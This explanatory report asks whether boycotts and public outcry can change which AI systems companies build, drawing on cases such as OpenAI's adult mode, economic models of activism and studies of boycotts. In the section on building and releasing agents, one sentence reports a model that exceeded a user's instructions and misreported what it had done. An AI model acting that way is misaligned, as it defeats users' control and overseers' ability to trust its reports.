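# Can Reputational Pressure Change Which AI Systems Companies Build?

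## What reputational pressure is and what would count as success

Reputational pressure is an attempt to change a company's conduct by damaging its reputation, or threatening to, without using the law. Opponents of nuclear power were using it in the 1970s, and campaigners now use it against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). It is unclear whether this pressure can change which AI systems companies build, or only what they say about them. The question is most pressing for autonomous agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human approval of each step.

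The results of reputational pressure vary widely. On April 28, 2025, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, posted a memo describing an "AI-first" company. Duolingo would phase out contractors whose work AI could do, and a team could hire only if it could not automate more of its work. Users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and Fortune (2025) reported that von Ahn walked the statement back a week later. *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes his revised statement as saying, "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do." *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo 'did not give enough context'* (Coacci, 2025) reports that in August he insisted the company had never laid off full-time employees. That reassurance did not cover the contractors the memo had proposed to replace.

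OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went further with a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. The company delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections described in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Six months later it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

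### Reputation, stigma and other causes

Outsiders use an individual firm's reputation to guess at the quality of its products and its likely behaviour. Stigma is a lasting judgment that an activity or a whole class of organisations is discredited. In *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, Devers, Dewett and colleagues trace it to labelling. A group of people links a firm to a category whose values the group rejects, and from then on sees the firm as an example of that category, with a "fundamental, deep-seated flaw". Members of the group react partly with disgust or fear, cut ties with the firm, and impose social and economic penalties. A better product can repair a poor reputation but does little against a stigma, because the group's objection is not about quality.

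Stigma also depends on the audience, and it can fall on lawful businesses such as tobacco companies. *Let’s Not “Taint” Stigma Research With Legitimacy, Please* argues that an organisation can be stigmatised and legitimate at the same time.

*Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (Piazza, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of response in a chapter written with Fabrizio Perretti. Firms can manage impressions or adopt defensive practices, which Piazza calls largely "cosmetic", or they can cut back the contested activity itself. A diversified company can cut back, but for a company with only one line of business, doing so is close to leaving the industry.

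Regulation and lawsuits can also end a project, but they work through a binding order or the threat of one. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) describes how Santa Cruz, California, ended its contract with Flock Safety, which sells networks of licence-plate cameras, after Flock told the city that its system violated two state laws. A product can also fail commercially because it costs too much or too few people want it. OpenAI discontinued Sora, a video generator that used vast computing resources relative to its revenue, in the same week that it shelved adult mode. A boycott also works through sales, but its participants leave because they disapprove of the company, whatever they think of the product.

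These causes can act together. For example, when advisers objected to adult mode, OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a review of why organisations abandon AI systems, offers a usable test. It treats feedback from outsiders or staff as a separate cause when the feedback amplifies a concern, or when managers take the concern seriously only because it came through that feedback.

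### A scale of outcomes

A concession is any step a targeted company takes towards a campaign's demand. Concessions can range from a sentence in an interview to the end of a research programme, so we can learn very little from a count of successful campaigns alone. The scale below separates the main outcomes.

| Outcome | What changes | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public statement | The company apologises, clarifies or promises | All of the contested work |
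| 2. Internal policy | New rules or reviews bind the staff | Any work that passes them |
| 3. Limit on customers or uses | The company refuses certain buyers or purposes | Development, and sales to everyone else |
| 4. Product withdrawn | The company stops selling, or cancels a launch | Research, internal use, related products |
| 5. Research stopped | The company ends the work behind the capability | The same research elsewhere |
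| 6. Activity reduced across the industry | All firms together do less of it | Whatever remains, and any later revival |

Duolingo's clarification belongs at the first level and OpenAI's retreat from adult mode at the fourth. OpenAI left the product decision open and planned to first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats. The levels are not evenly spaced, and a higher one is not always worth more. For example, refusing one important customer can matter more than withdrawing a product that hardly anyone used.

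A symbolic response improves a company's image but leaves the contested activity unchanged. Many public statements are symbolic, and so is an internal policy that forbids nothing the company was doing.

### Displacement and reversal

Levels one to five describe a single company. Displacement occurs when the target gives up the contested activity but it continues at another firm, in another country or out of public view. Suppose a company drops a project and rivals take over nine tenths of the work. The campaign has removed only one tenth of the activity, even though its target complied in full. The Next Web points out that smaller, less scrutinised companies already sell AI-generated adult content. OpenAI's decision therefore kept one large brand out of a market that continues without it.

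Displacement may be only partial, because the firms that take over may be slower or lack the computing power. Those limits make it hard to copy a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They matter less once someone has released an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify its trained parameters. The developer can't recall those copies, even if it later gives in to pressure.

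Reversal means a company resumes an activity it gave up under pressure. Chappidi and Singh call the return of abandoned AI systems "a likely outcome", though they did not measure how often it happens. Their examples show several ways a retreat can be incomplete. Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued operations in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and reintroduced the rest. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

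Companies give things up more easily when they can build or sell something else that makes up for part of the loss. After its retreats of March 2026, OpenAI said it would move resources to robotics and autonomous software agents. For anyone worried about agents, that shift was a drawback of the concession.

### Four routes to a decision

Activists, journalists and scientists rarely control anything a company needs, so they have to influence people who do, mainly customers, employees, investors and officials.

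Customers can apply reputational pressure by leaving or threatening to leave, as in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT. The effect can be visible but modest. Customer Experience Dive reported that Duolingo's daily users grew 40% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, compared with 60% a year earlier. Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, blamed his remarks about AI for the result, which was at the low end of the company's expectations.

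Employees learn about projects before the public does, and the company needs their labour to finish them. Some OpenAI staff doubted that adult mode fitted the company's stated mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Investors compare a product's likely profit with the harm it could do to the rest of the business. Some OpenAI investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for something with "relatively small upside", an objection that may have been decisive, according to The Next Web.

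Officials can apply pressure without legislating, through letters, public criticism and decisions about what to buy. Gioino reports that at least 30 US cities have cancelled contracts with Flock since the start of 2025, and the mayor of Flagstaff, Arizona, cited "community outrage". Flock operates in more than 5,000 cities, so the known cancellations are less than 1% of the total.

### The attribution problem

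Reputational pressure usually reaches a company by several routes at once, alongside the company's own reasons for acting. In October 2025 Ring, Amazon's home-camera business, agreed to connect a service called Community Requests to Flock's software, so that police could more easily ask residents for footage. In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for a different feature, Search Party, which scans neighbours' cameras for a lost dog. Many viewers found it sinister. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of abuse and Senator Edward Markey wrote to Amazon, according to WRTV's *Ring and Flock cancel camera partnership amid outcry*. BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott* reports that some owners returned their cameras for refunds. Ring and Flock cancelled the integration on February 12.

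Ring said that the integration would have required "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", but the timing suggests that the outcry mattered. Still, the integration had never gone live, so it was easy to drop, and in March Ring's founder was still defending Search Party, the feature that had caused the outcry.

The adult mode case is also hard to interpret, because any one of several factors might have been enough to explain the outcome. Besides the objections, engineers had trouble filtering illegal content out of the model's output, the system for estimating users' ages misclassified about one person in ten, and investors wanted the company to concentrate on business software.

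Companies have little reason to say whether reputational pressure changed their decisions. Admitting that a campaign worked invites another, while citing costs offends nobody. Chappidi and Singh note that when Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted over misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintenance. Accounts can also exaggerate the effect of reputation. A company may be more comfortable blaming slow growth on a clumsy remark than on a weakness in its product, and campaigners have reasons to claim credit. Systems that are never built leave the least evidence, so the record overrepresents public disputes about finished products.

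The useful test is whether the company would have taken the same step at the same time without the pressure. Internal documents can help answer this, as can a comparison with rivals that had the same costs and technical problems but faced no campaign.

### What an autonomous agent is

Scales of machine autonomy are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. A common scale for AI agents is the five-level one that Feng, McDonald and Zhang present in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and they illustrate every level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

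| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work; the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for preferences; the user can comment or pause it, but not take over |
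| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for passwords, obstacles or consequential steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

The autonomous agents of concern here are at levels 4 and 5, with some at level 3. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used products and placed ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of published scales, repeats an earlier judgment that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Much of this disagreement is about what "fully autonomous" means. A browser agent reaches level 5 if the user cannot intervene during a task, even though a person chose the task.

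Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A campaign can therefore demand that agents seek human approval more often without demanding a weaker model. This is a much smaller demand than that of researchers who want nobody to develop fully autonomous agents.

Agents now write and run software, fill in forms, make bookings and carry out routine office work. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, passed 20 million weekly users in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June. The two companies are competing for business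 customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*.

Many other companies sell agents, but few supply the models inside them. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 came from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies incorporated in China. Nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The main exceptions were products from Chinese developers with their own models. Pressure on the three American suppliers could reach most of these products, but Chinese developers would be an obvious place for the work to move.

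### Building, releasing, permitting and using

A demand that a company "stop" an agent can refer to any of four decisions: whether to build a capability, whether to release it, which uses to permit, and whether to use it internally. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model after tests showed that it could exceed a user's instructions and misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the launch had been due in October. OpenAI had already built the model, and the reported reason for cancelling its release was the test results, not a campaign.

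Limits on use leave a product on sale. Flock says that it automatically blocks immigration-related searches across California, where its cameras otherwise keep working.

Internal use is the hardest of the four for outsiders to see. Staufer and colleagues covered only publicly available products, which excludes systems that companies run only for themselves. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic disclosed in May 2026 that Claude could complete more than 80% of the company's own code. A developer that withdrew its coding agent from sale could still use it to build the next model.

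## What formal models predict about when a company gives in

Economists study reputational pressure as part of "private politics", in which activists bargain with companies directly. Their models treat the company and its critics as opponents who each weigh what they could lose and gain. The models cannot measure those losses in a given dispute, but they help explain why two companies facing the same protest may respond differently.

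### Demand, threat and reward

*Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) set out an early version of the theory. In the model, an activist wants a company to change how it makes something, for the benefit of people whose interests the activist supports. The activist has no authority over the company, so the activist's influence depends on the possibility that the public will back the cause. Baron distinguishes companies that make the change because it is profitable, because their managers are altruistic, or because they feel threatened. A campaign also affects competition, because a company's rivals gain an advantage if it alone takes on an extra cost.

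David Baron and Daniel Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007) describes a campaign as a demand, a threat of harm if the company refuses, and a promised reward if it agrees. The reward may be public praise or an end to the campaign. A bigger threat can support a bigger demand, but the company must also believe the promise, because it gains little by agreeing if it expects its critics to return soon with a new demand.

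Activists also choose whom to target. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, advises them to look for multinational consumer goods companies whose customers can easily switch. Greenpeace picked Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the 2000 Sydney Olympics, because its drinks machines used refrigerant gases that contribute to global warming. Coca-Cola agreed to eliminate the gases by the 2004 Games. Because the demand concerned only the refrigerant, the company could comply and keep selling the same products.

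A campaign with a popular cause can fail if it chooses its target poorly. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson asked the brewer Anheuser-Busch to place 15% of its bank deposits and purchases with black-owned businesses, and threatened a national boycott. Beer boycotts are easy to join because drinkers can easily switch brands, but Anheuser-Busch already had a record of hiring and buying from minorities, and good relations with black leaders in its home city, St. Louis. It sent a black vice president to hold press conferences in the cities where Jackson was appearing, and Jackson never got the agreement he wanted.

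Some companies change early to avoid becoming targets. Baron compares this with the presidential veto. Congress writes its bills with the veto in mind, so the small number of vetoes is a poor measure of the president's power. A count of campaigns may likewise understate what activists achieve. Companies that can change cheaply may do so before anyone protests, so the open conflicts that remain are with companies for which change is more expensive.

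*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) extends the theory to activist groups that cooperate with companies instead of confronting them. McDonald's worked with one such group, Environmental Defense, on a 1991 plan of 40 steps to cut its solid waste by 80%. Confrontation by one group can help another cooperate. According to *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, pressure from the more radical group RAN made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for the office-supplies retailer Staples.

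### Boycotts as contests of endurance

Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) models a boycott as a contest of endurance. The boycott harms both sides while it lasts, and it ends when the company changes its practice or the activists give up.

Suppose a boycott costs a company $5 million a month, and meeting the activists' demand would cost it $60 million. Waiting another month makes sense only if the activists have more than a one in twelve chance of giving up during that month. The activists make a similar calculation about their own money and their supporters' patience. Each side therefore gains by appearing willing to hold out, and a company may accept heavy losses if it thinks the protest will soon fade.

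The outcome also depends on the government. If no regulator is likely to act, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and private politics helps activists at the companies' expense. If a regulator is ready to act, companies regulate themselves to prevent a law. Egorov and Harstad find that private politics then benefits companies and harms activists, who might have got a stricter rule by waiting. For example, a company facing a 50% chance of a law that would cost it $100 million would adopt a $30 million voluntary code if the code made the law unlikely.

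One implication is that boycotts should be rarer in closely regulated industries. Egorov (2018) gives the example of airlines, writing that boycotts against them rarely catch on, even after an incident as shocking as the dragging of a passenger from a flight.

### Leaving a company or pressing it from within

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares two strategies for people who object to a company. They can exit, by selling their shares, buying elsewhere or refusing to work there, or, if they are shareholders, they can stay and use their voice by voting. In the model, each firm either causes environmental harm worth *h* or pays a cost *d* to become clean. Each person gives some weight, λ, to the welfare of others. Someone with a λ of 0.01 would pay up to $1 to spare other people $100 of harm.

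Small shareholders need very little altruism to vote for the less harmful option, because each pays only a tiny part of the cost. In 1984, for example, the chemical company DuPont could either incinerate a toxic chemical for $19 million or release it into the Ohio River, where it would do an estimated $350 million of harm. DuPont released it. Incineration would have cost a family that owned about 20% of the company $3.8 million, so the family would have favoured it only with a λ above about 0.01. It would have cost an investor with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 in today's market 19 cents. If most shareholders are like that investor and care about others at all, they vote to incinerate.

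Exit requires much more of people. Boycotters pay extra for the clean product, and when they stop buying the dirty one, it gets cheaper and attracts other buyers. Broccardo and colleagues prove that nobody boycotts if even the most altruistic consumer values the avoided harm at less than three quarters of the clean-up cost (λ*h* < ¾*d*). They also apply DuPont's figures to a whole economy of firms whose investors can sell their shares. Every firm becomes clean only if every investor would give up 19 cents for a social gain of about $4.70. If investors vote instead, it is enough that most of them would give up 19 cents for a social gain of $331 million.

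A boycott by workers follows the same logic, but it is more likely to succeed when the company needs skills that few people have. If one employer dominates the market for those skills and enough workers refuse to join, the employer may change its practice so it can hire them. In that case, the workers can boycott without losing anything.

The case for voting depends on the vote being binding and on everyone knowing the harm and the cost. Shareholders have no such power where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook, or where the company is private. A takeover can also undo a successful vote, because the buyer can pay slightly more than the clean company is worth, return to the dirty method and keep the extra profit. However, legal defences now make hostile takeovers difficult in the United States.

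Boycotters have trouble committing to exit. Once companies have cleaned up, boycotters are tempted to go back to the cheaper dirty product, and a company that foresees this can ignore their threat. Large organisations can make more believable threats because outsiders can check what they do. For example, anyone could see whether Unilever kept its 2020 promise to stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year.

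The model also treats people's values as fixed, which the authors call its biggest limitation. A shareholder vote makes the news twice at most, but a boycott can do so every time somebody famous joins. A small, determined group may therefore achieve more by leaving than the model predicts.

### A rule for conceding

These models suggest a simple rule, though none of them states it in this form. A company concedes when:

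*expected damage from a continued campaign > profit forgone − profit recovered by a substitute*

The left-hand side includes only the damage that the concession would prevent. If critics will keep attacking the company whatever it does, it has no reason to give in. The table applies the rule to three invented companies that face the same campaign. One is diversified, and the contested product is a small part of its business. The other two sell only the contested product and differ only in how good a substitute they have.

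| Invented figures, $ million over three years | Diversified | Specialist, poor substitute | Specialist, good substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the contested product | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| Profit a substitute would recover | 20 | 50 | 520 |
| Net cost of conceding | 40 | 550 | 80 |
| Loss if the campaign takes hold | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that it takes hold | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected damage | 60 | 90 | 90 |
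| Decision | Concedes | Refuses | Concedes |

The diversified company gives in to protect its other products, an argument some of OpenAI's investors also made against adult mode. It would refuse if it thought the campaign had less than a 20% chance of taking hold. The specialist with a poor substitute would refuse even if it were certain to lose $300 million. Under this rule, a company with one product and no substitute should never give that product up, because a campaign cannot take away more profit than the company would lose by conceding. Activists who face such a company may do better to help it find another product than to intensify the protest.

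The rule applies separately to each step a company could take. The specialist that refuses to withdraw its product might still turn away a few controversial customers at a cost of $40 million, if that would end the campaign. Companies will probably choose the cheapest step that satisfies their critics. If the public cannot tell a symbolic response from a real change, that step will usually be a symbolic one.

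### How much of the activity disappears

A simple formula shows how displacement reduces the effect of a concession:

*net reduction = activity withdrawn × (1 − share that others replace)*

Suppose a company gives up 100 units of an activity a year and its rivals eventually replace 90% of them. If they do so immediately, the campaign removes 10 units a year, or 50 over five years. If rivals need two years to build the capacity and replace nothing until then, the campaign removes 100 units in each of the first two years and 10 in each of the next three, for a total of 230, more than four times as many. From the third year on, the campaign removes 10 units a year in both cases. In the second case, then, it mostly achieves a delay, and the value of that delay depends on what people do with the time.

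The boycott model of Broccardo and colleagues contains a version of this formula. If a fraction *v* of consumers boycott dirty products, the share of firms that become clean is *v* × [1 − *k*(1 − *v*)]. The term *k*(1 − *v*) is the share of the boycott's effect that other buyers offset. The number *k* is higher when cleaning up is expensive and when a small price drop attracts other buyers. With an invented *k* of 0.8, a boycott by 20% of consumers turns only about 7% of firms clean, because other buyers offset 64% of its effect. A boycott by half of consumers turns 30% of firms clean. Boycotts therefore become more effective per person as they grow, and small ones may achieve almost nothing.

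The formula measures activity, not harm. If the work moves to a less careful company, total harm can rise even as total activity falls.

### Why the threat of exposure can lead to silence

Activists get much of their information about companies from the companies themselves. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, model how a company decides what to publish when an activist may expose it. They define greenwash as publishing good news about environmental or social performance while holding back the bad, to create an overly positive image. For example, electric utilities in a voluntary US programme reported cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2003, while their total emissions rose.

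In the model, a company has two activities, each of which succeeds or fails. Managers may or may not learn the results before they publish. They can withhold a result but cannot lie about one. If the company reports a success and says nothing about the other activity, the activist investigates and punishes the company if it finds a hidden failure. The activist does not punish a company that publishes nothing.

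In an example with invented inputs, a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, activities succeed 80% of the time, and managers learn each result half the time. A company knows that one of its two activities succeeded and the other failed. According to the model, investors value the two activities at 1 in total if the company publishes both results, but at 1.67 if it publishes only the success, because they can't tell whether the managers know the other result. Without an activist, the company therefore greenwashes by publishing only the success.

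Now suppose greenwashing carries an expected penalty of 1. The company's best choice is to publish nothing. Investors know that most activities succeed and that managers are often uninformed, so they value the silent company at 1.27. The threat of a penalty prevents a misleading report, but it also keeps the public from learning about the success.

If managers instead learn each outcome 90% of the time, investors suspect that a silent company is hiding something and value it at only 0.57, so the company publishes both results. In general, when the penalty is high enough to rule out greenwashing, a company with mixed results stays silent if *r* > 1/(2 − θ), where *r* is the chance that an activity succeeds and θ is the chance that managers know the outcome. Pressure thus silences companies that outsiders expect to do well but that know little about their own effects, while leading companies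 with poor prospects and good internal records to disclose more.

This gives companies a reason not to investigate themselves, since ignorance makes their silence easier to excuse. Lyon and Maxwell see this as an argument for public policies that encourage companies to measure their own impacts. An AI developer would face the same choice over safety tests. If critics attack it for publishing only some results, it could publish all of them, publish none or run fewer tests.

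The prediction of more openness has better evidence than the prediction of silence. Lyon and Maxwell cite Reid and Toffel (2009), who found that shareholder resolutions did more to make companies disclose climate information in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and transport, than in others. For silence, they rely mainly on interviews in which managers said they avoided promoting their good works for fear of seeming self-serving. The activist in their model also follows a fixed rule, whereas real campaigners could learn to punish silence too.

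It is also unclear whether a company protects itself by keeping quiet about its good conduct. Lyon and Maxwell observe that BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, drew more criticism than Exxon, which was openly sceptical. But Baron describes a 2001 boycott of Exxon Mobil by groups that targeted it for denying that burning oil causes global warming. Still, activists could hold BP to its green image, and in 2002 BP left a lobbying group that wanted to open an Arctic wildlife refuge to drilling.

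### Where real companies depart from the models

The models mostly treat a company as a single decision-maker that wants to maximise its value. Shell did not behave like one in 1995, when Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure, in deep water. Greenpeace activists occupied the structure, and a boycott cut sales at Shell's German petrol stations by 20% to 30%. Shell Germany was losing the customers, but Shell UK controlled the disposal. While Shell UK was still towing the structure towards the dump site, Shell Germany suggested that the project could be halted. Shell UK gave in that June. When one part of a company suffers the damage and another makes the decision, the company may hold out longer than the rule predicts.

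The strength of a campaign is also weak evidence that its demand is right. Greenpeace estimated that the Brent Spar held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, against Shell's estimate of about 100, and later apologised for the error. An article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the structure would probably have done minimal environmental damage. Such cases can also arise in Broccardo and colleagues' model, where exit can push companies into changes that cost society more than the harm they prevent.

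Founders with strong convictions depart from the models in another way. In the table above, the diversified company's expected damage exceeds the net cost of conceding by $20 million. A founder who controls the votes and would give up more than $20 million to keep the project will refuse. A founder who already shares the critics' worries may concede even when the expected damage is less than the net cost of conceding, and observers may then overestimate the campaign's influence. Founders who expect pressure can also prepare for it, for instance by giving their own shares extra votes.

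Competition limits how far founders can act on such convictions. Broccardo and colleagues point out that investors will not pay the full cost of starting a company that plans to give up profit for social reasons if they can fund one that does not. An established company has already paid its start-up costs, so it can afford to earn less. A founder is therefore freer to act on scruples in a profitable company than in a start-up that still needs to raise money.

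## Statistical studies of boycotts and protests

Researchers have estimated how much campaigns damage companies, mostly by collecting newspaper reports of boycotts and comparing them with company records. Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, wrote or co-wrote much of this work. His central finding is that boycotts work mainly through news coverage and much less through lost sales.

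### How often companies give in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already declined.

King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) covers the same years and explains how he coded the outcomes. A company counted as conceding if it publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands. The 2011 study required both within six months. Promises counted whether or not the company kept them, so some concessions may have been symbolic.

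Some companies facing boycotts made real but small concessions. Jesse Jackson had failed to get an agreement from Anheuser-Busch in 1982. In 2001 he called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would increase its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%.

Published accounts give different success rates for boycotts. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* repeats a summary of the 2008 study in which 53 of 144 companies (37%) conceded. *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a press release from King's own school, the Kellogg School of Management, gives about 25%.

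The lower figure probably comes from the 2011 paper, which states that "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts win some concession. King took that minimum from several earlier studies, including his own, and a rate of 37% is consistent with it. The press release seems to present the minimum as an estimate. One figure may also be a rate per boycott and the other a rate per company, and these can differ because one boycott can have several targets. King's 2011 data contain 133 boycotts and 189 targets.

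*A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) later found a rate close to the lower figure. It followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009 and found 210 boycotts against them, of which 22.4% ended in a concession. Its data came from press releases as well as newspapers, which may have added obscure boycotts to the sample. By any of these counts, most boycotts did not win even a promise.

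### What news coverage does

Even heavy coverage in King's data amounted to only a few articles. After the first report of a boycott, the average target received 0.59 further articles in five national newspapers over six months, and no target received more than six. The number of articles affected whether a company conceded, but their tone did not. King suggests that even a company that gets its side into the news still has to counter a bad first impression.

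Activists can attract more of this coverage through their choice of organisers, supporters and targets. Boycotts by large organisations received more than ten times as many further articles as boycotts by informal groups, and support from a celebrity or other public figure almost quadrupled the number. Targets near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired companies received 4.4 times as much coverage as those not on the list.

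Disney had all of these characteristics in 1997, when the National Hispanic Media Coalition called a boycott over its poor record of hiring Latino executives. The group had more than a million members and the support of local politicians, and all five newspapers covered the dispute. Disney's sales held up, but its share price fell 3.48% below the expected level. The company eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to senior positions. A group of parents of murdered children boycotted Benetton in 2000 for using death row inmates as models, but they could not keep the story in the news, and the brand suffered little harm.

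Coverage may partly reflect how serious the accusation is. Newspapers probably write more about serious complaints, and companies might respond to those complaints even without the coverage. More coverage does not always help activists, since research on companies leaving stigmatised industries has found the opposite effect when coverage is heavy.

### How much share prices fall

To measure the financial damage, King calculated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, using the 239 trading days before the boycott. He then compared the expected return with the actual return on the day of the announcement and the day after. He excluded cases where the company had other important news, such as an earnings report.

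On average, shares fell 0.46% below the expected level. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $46 million. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, so shares in many of the boycotted companies must have risen. Large companies lost more, while companies with plenty of cash or a high place on *Fortune*'s list lost less.

Several other figures are in circulation, and they measure different things.

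| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.46%, or "half a percent" | Average fall over the two days that begin with the announcement of a boycott |
| 0.43% | The same average in the paper's summary statistics |
| 0.49% to 0.70% | How much lower the return is on a new day of coverage for each earlier article; the estimate varies with the other factors in the calculation |
| "Nearly 1 percent" a day | The press release's loose version of the 0.70% estimate |
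| 1.03% | Average fall over the 26 days around a protest, from 1962 to 1990 |

The press release also states that shares fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage, but this is a misreading of the result. The estimate measures how the effect of a day of coverage changes as earlier coverage accumulates. If four articles have already appeared, King's model predicts a return 2.1 percentage points lower on the next day of coverage than if only one has appeared. With an average amount of earlier coverage, the model predicts a rise of 0.37%. Investors seem to ignore the first few reports and start to worry if the story continues.

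The figure for protests comes from 342 demonstrations against US companies that the *New York Times* reported. Excluding companies that had other major news in the same period reduces it to 0.40%. Over two days the fall was about 0.3%, similar to the effect of a boycott. Protests about the treatment of workers or consumers did much more damage than protests about other subjects, perhaps because investors feared strikes or a loss of customers. Protests about the environment had no clear effect.

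Some studies find that share prices fall after a boycott, but Paul Koku and colleagues reported in 1997 that shares in boycotted companies rose. Investors might welcome a boycott if it draws attention to a practice that saves the company money, or if they expect the company to resist.

It is also unclear whether a fall in the share price makes a company more likely to concede. King argues that the effect becomes negligible once he controls for news coverage. His figures support this only weakly, because the estimated effect is 0.10 with or without that control, and only its statistical significance changes. If he is right, managers either fear bad publicity for its own sake or see risks in it that investors do not.

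### Whether boycotters stop buying

Most boycotts do not reduce sales much, according to King in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017). People who denounce a company often keep buying from it out of habit, he says, and many boycotters were never customers. Animal rights activists who boycott the fried chicken chain KFC, for example, were not buying its food anyway.

Danye Wang, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, studied consumer campaigns using records of store visits and card payments for more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. She found that such campaigns rarely succeed and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company, according to the Tippie College of Business article *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*.

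Boycotts sometimes raise sales. In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the food company Goya, praised President Donald Trump at the White House. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more of the company's products. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* describes a study of the effect by Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu. Posts and news stories about the boycott outnumbered those about the buycott, yet Goya's sales rose by 22%. The increase came largely from new buyers in strongly Republican areas and disappeared within three weeks.

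In the boycott model of Broccardo and colleagues, a boycott makes the product cheaper, so other buyers offset part of the lost demand. In the Goya boycott, new buyers more than offset the loss, and they bought for political reasons. A campaign that divides the public along party lines can therefore help its target, at least briefly. The volume of criticism on social media is also a poor guide to what customers will do.

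In one exception, conservatives boycotted the beer Bud Light in 2023 after it worked with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney. Over the next three months its US sales were about 28% lower than in the same period of earlier years, and the initial fall was steeper in Republican counties.

Chinese consumers boycotted French goods in 2008 after protesters disrupted the Olympic torch relay in Paris. *French Automobiles and the Chinese Boycotts of 2008* (Hong, Hu and colleagues, 2011) found that French car brands lost market share in China but had no similar declines in other countries. The indoor cycling chain SoulCycle lost business in 2019 when its customers objected to an investor's fundraiser for Trump, according to Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*.

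In all three cases, many of the objectors were existing or likely customers who could easily buy something similar elsewhere. This fits Baron's advice to target companies whose customers can easily switch. But none of the objections concerned how the company made its product or what the product did.

### What companies do instead of conceding

A company can also answer a boycott by talking about something else. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes that the group considered violent and anti-Christian. After two months Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

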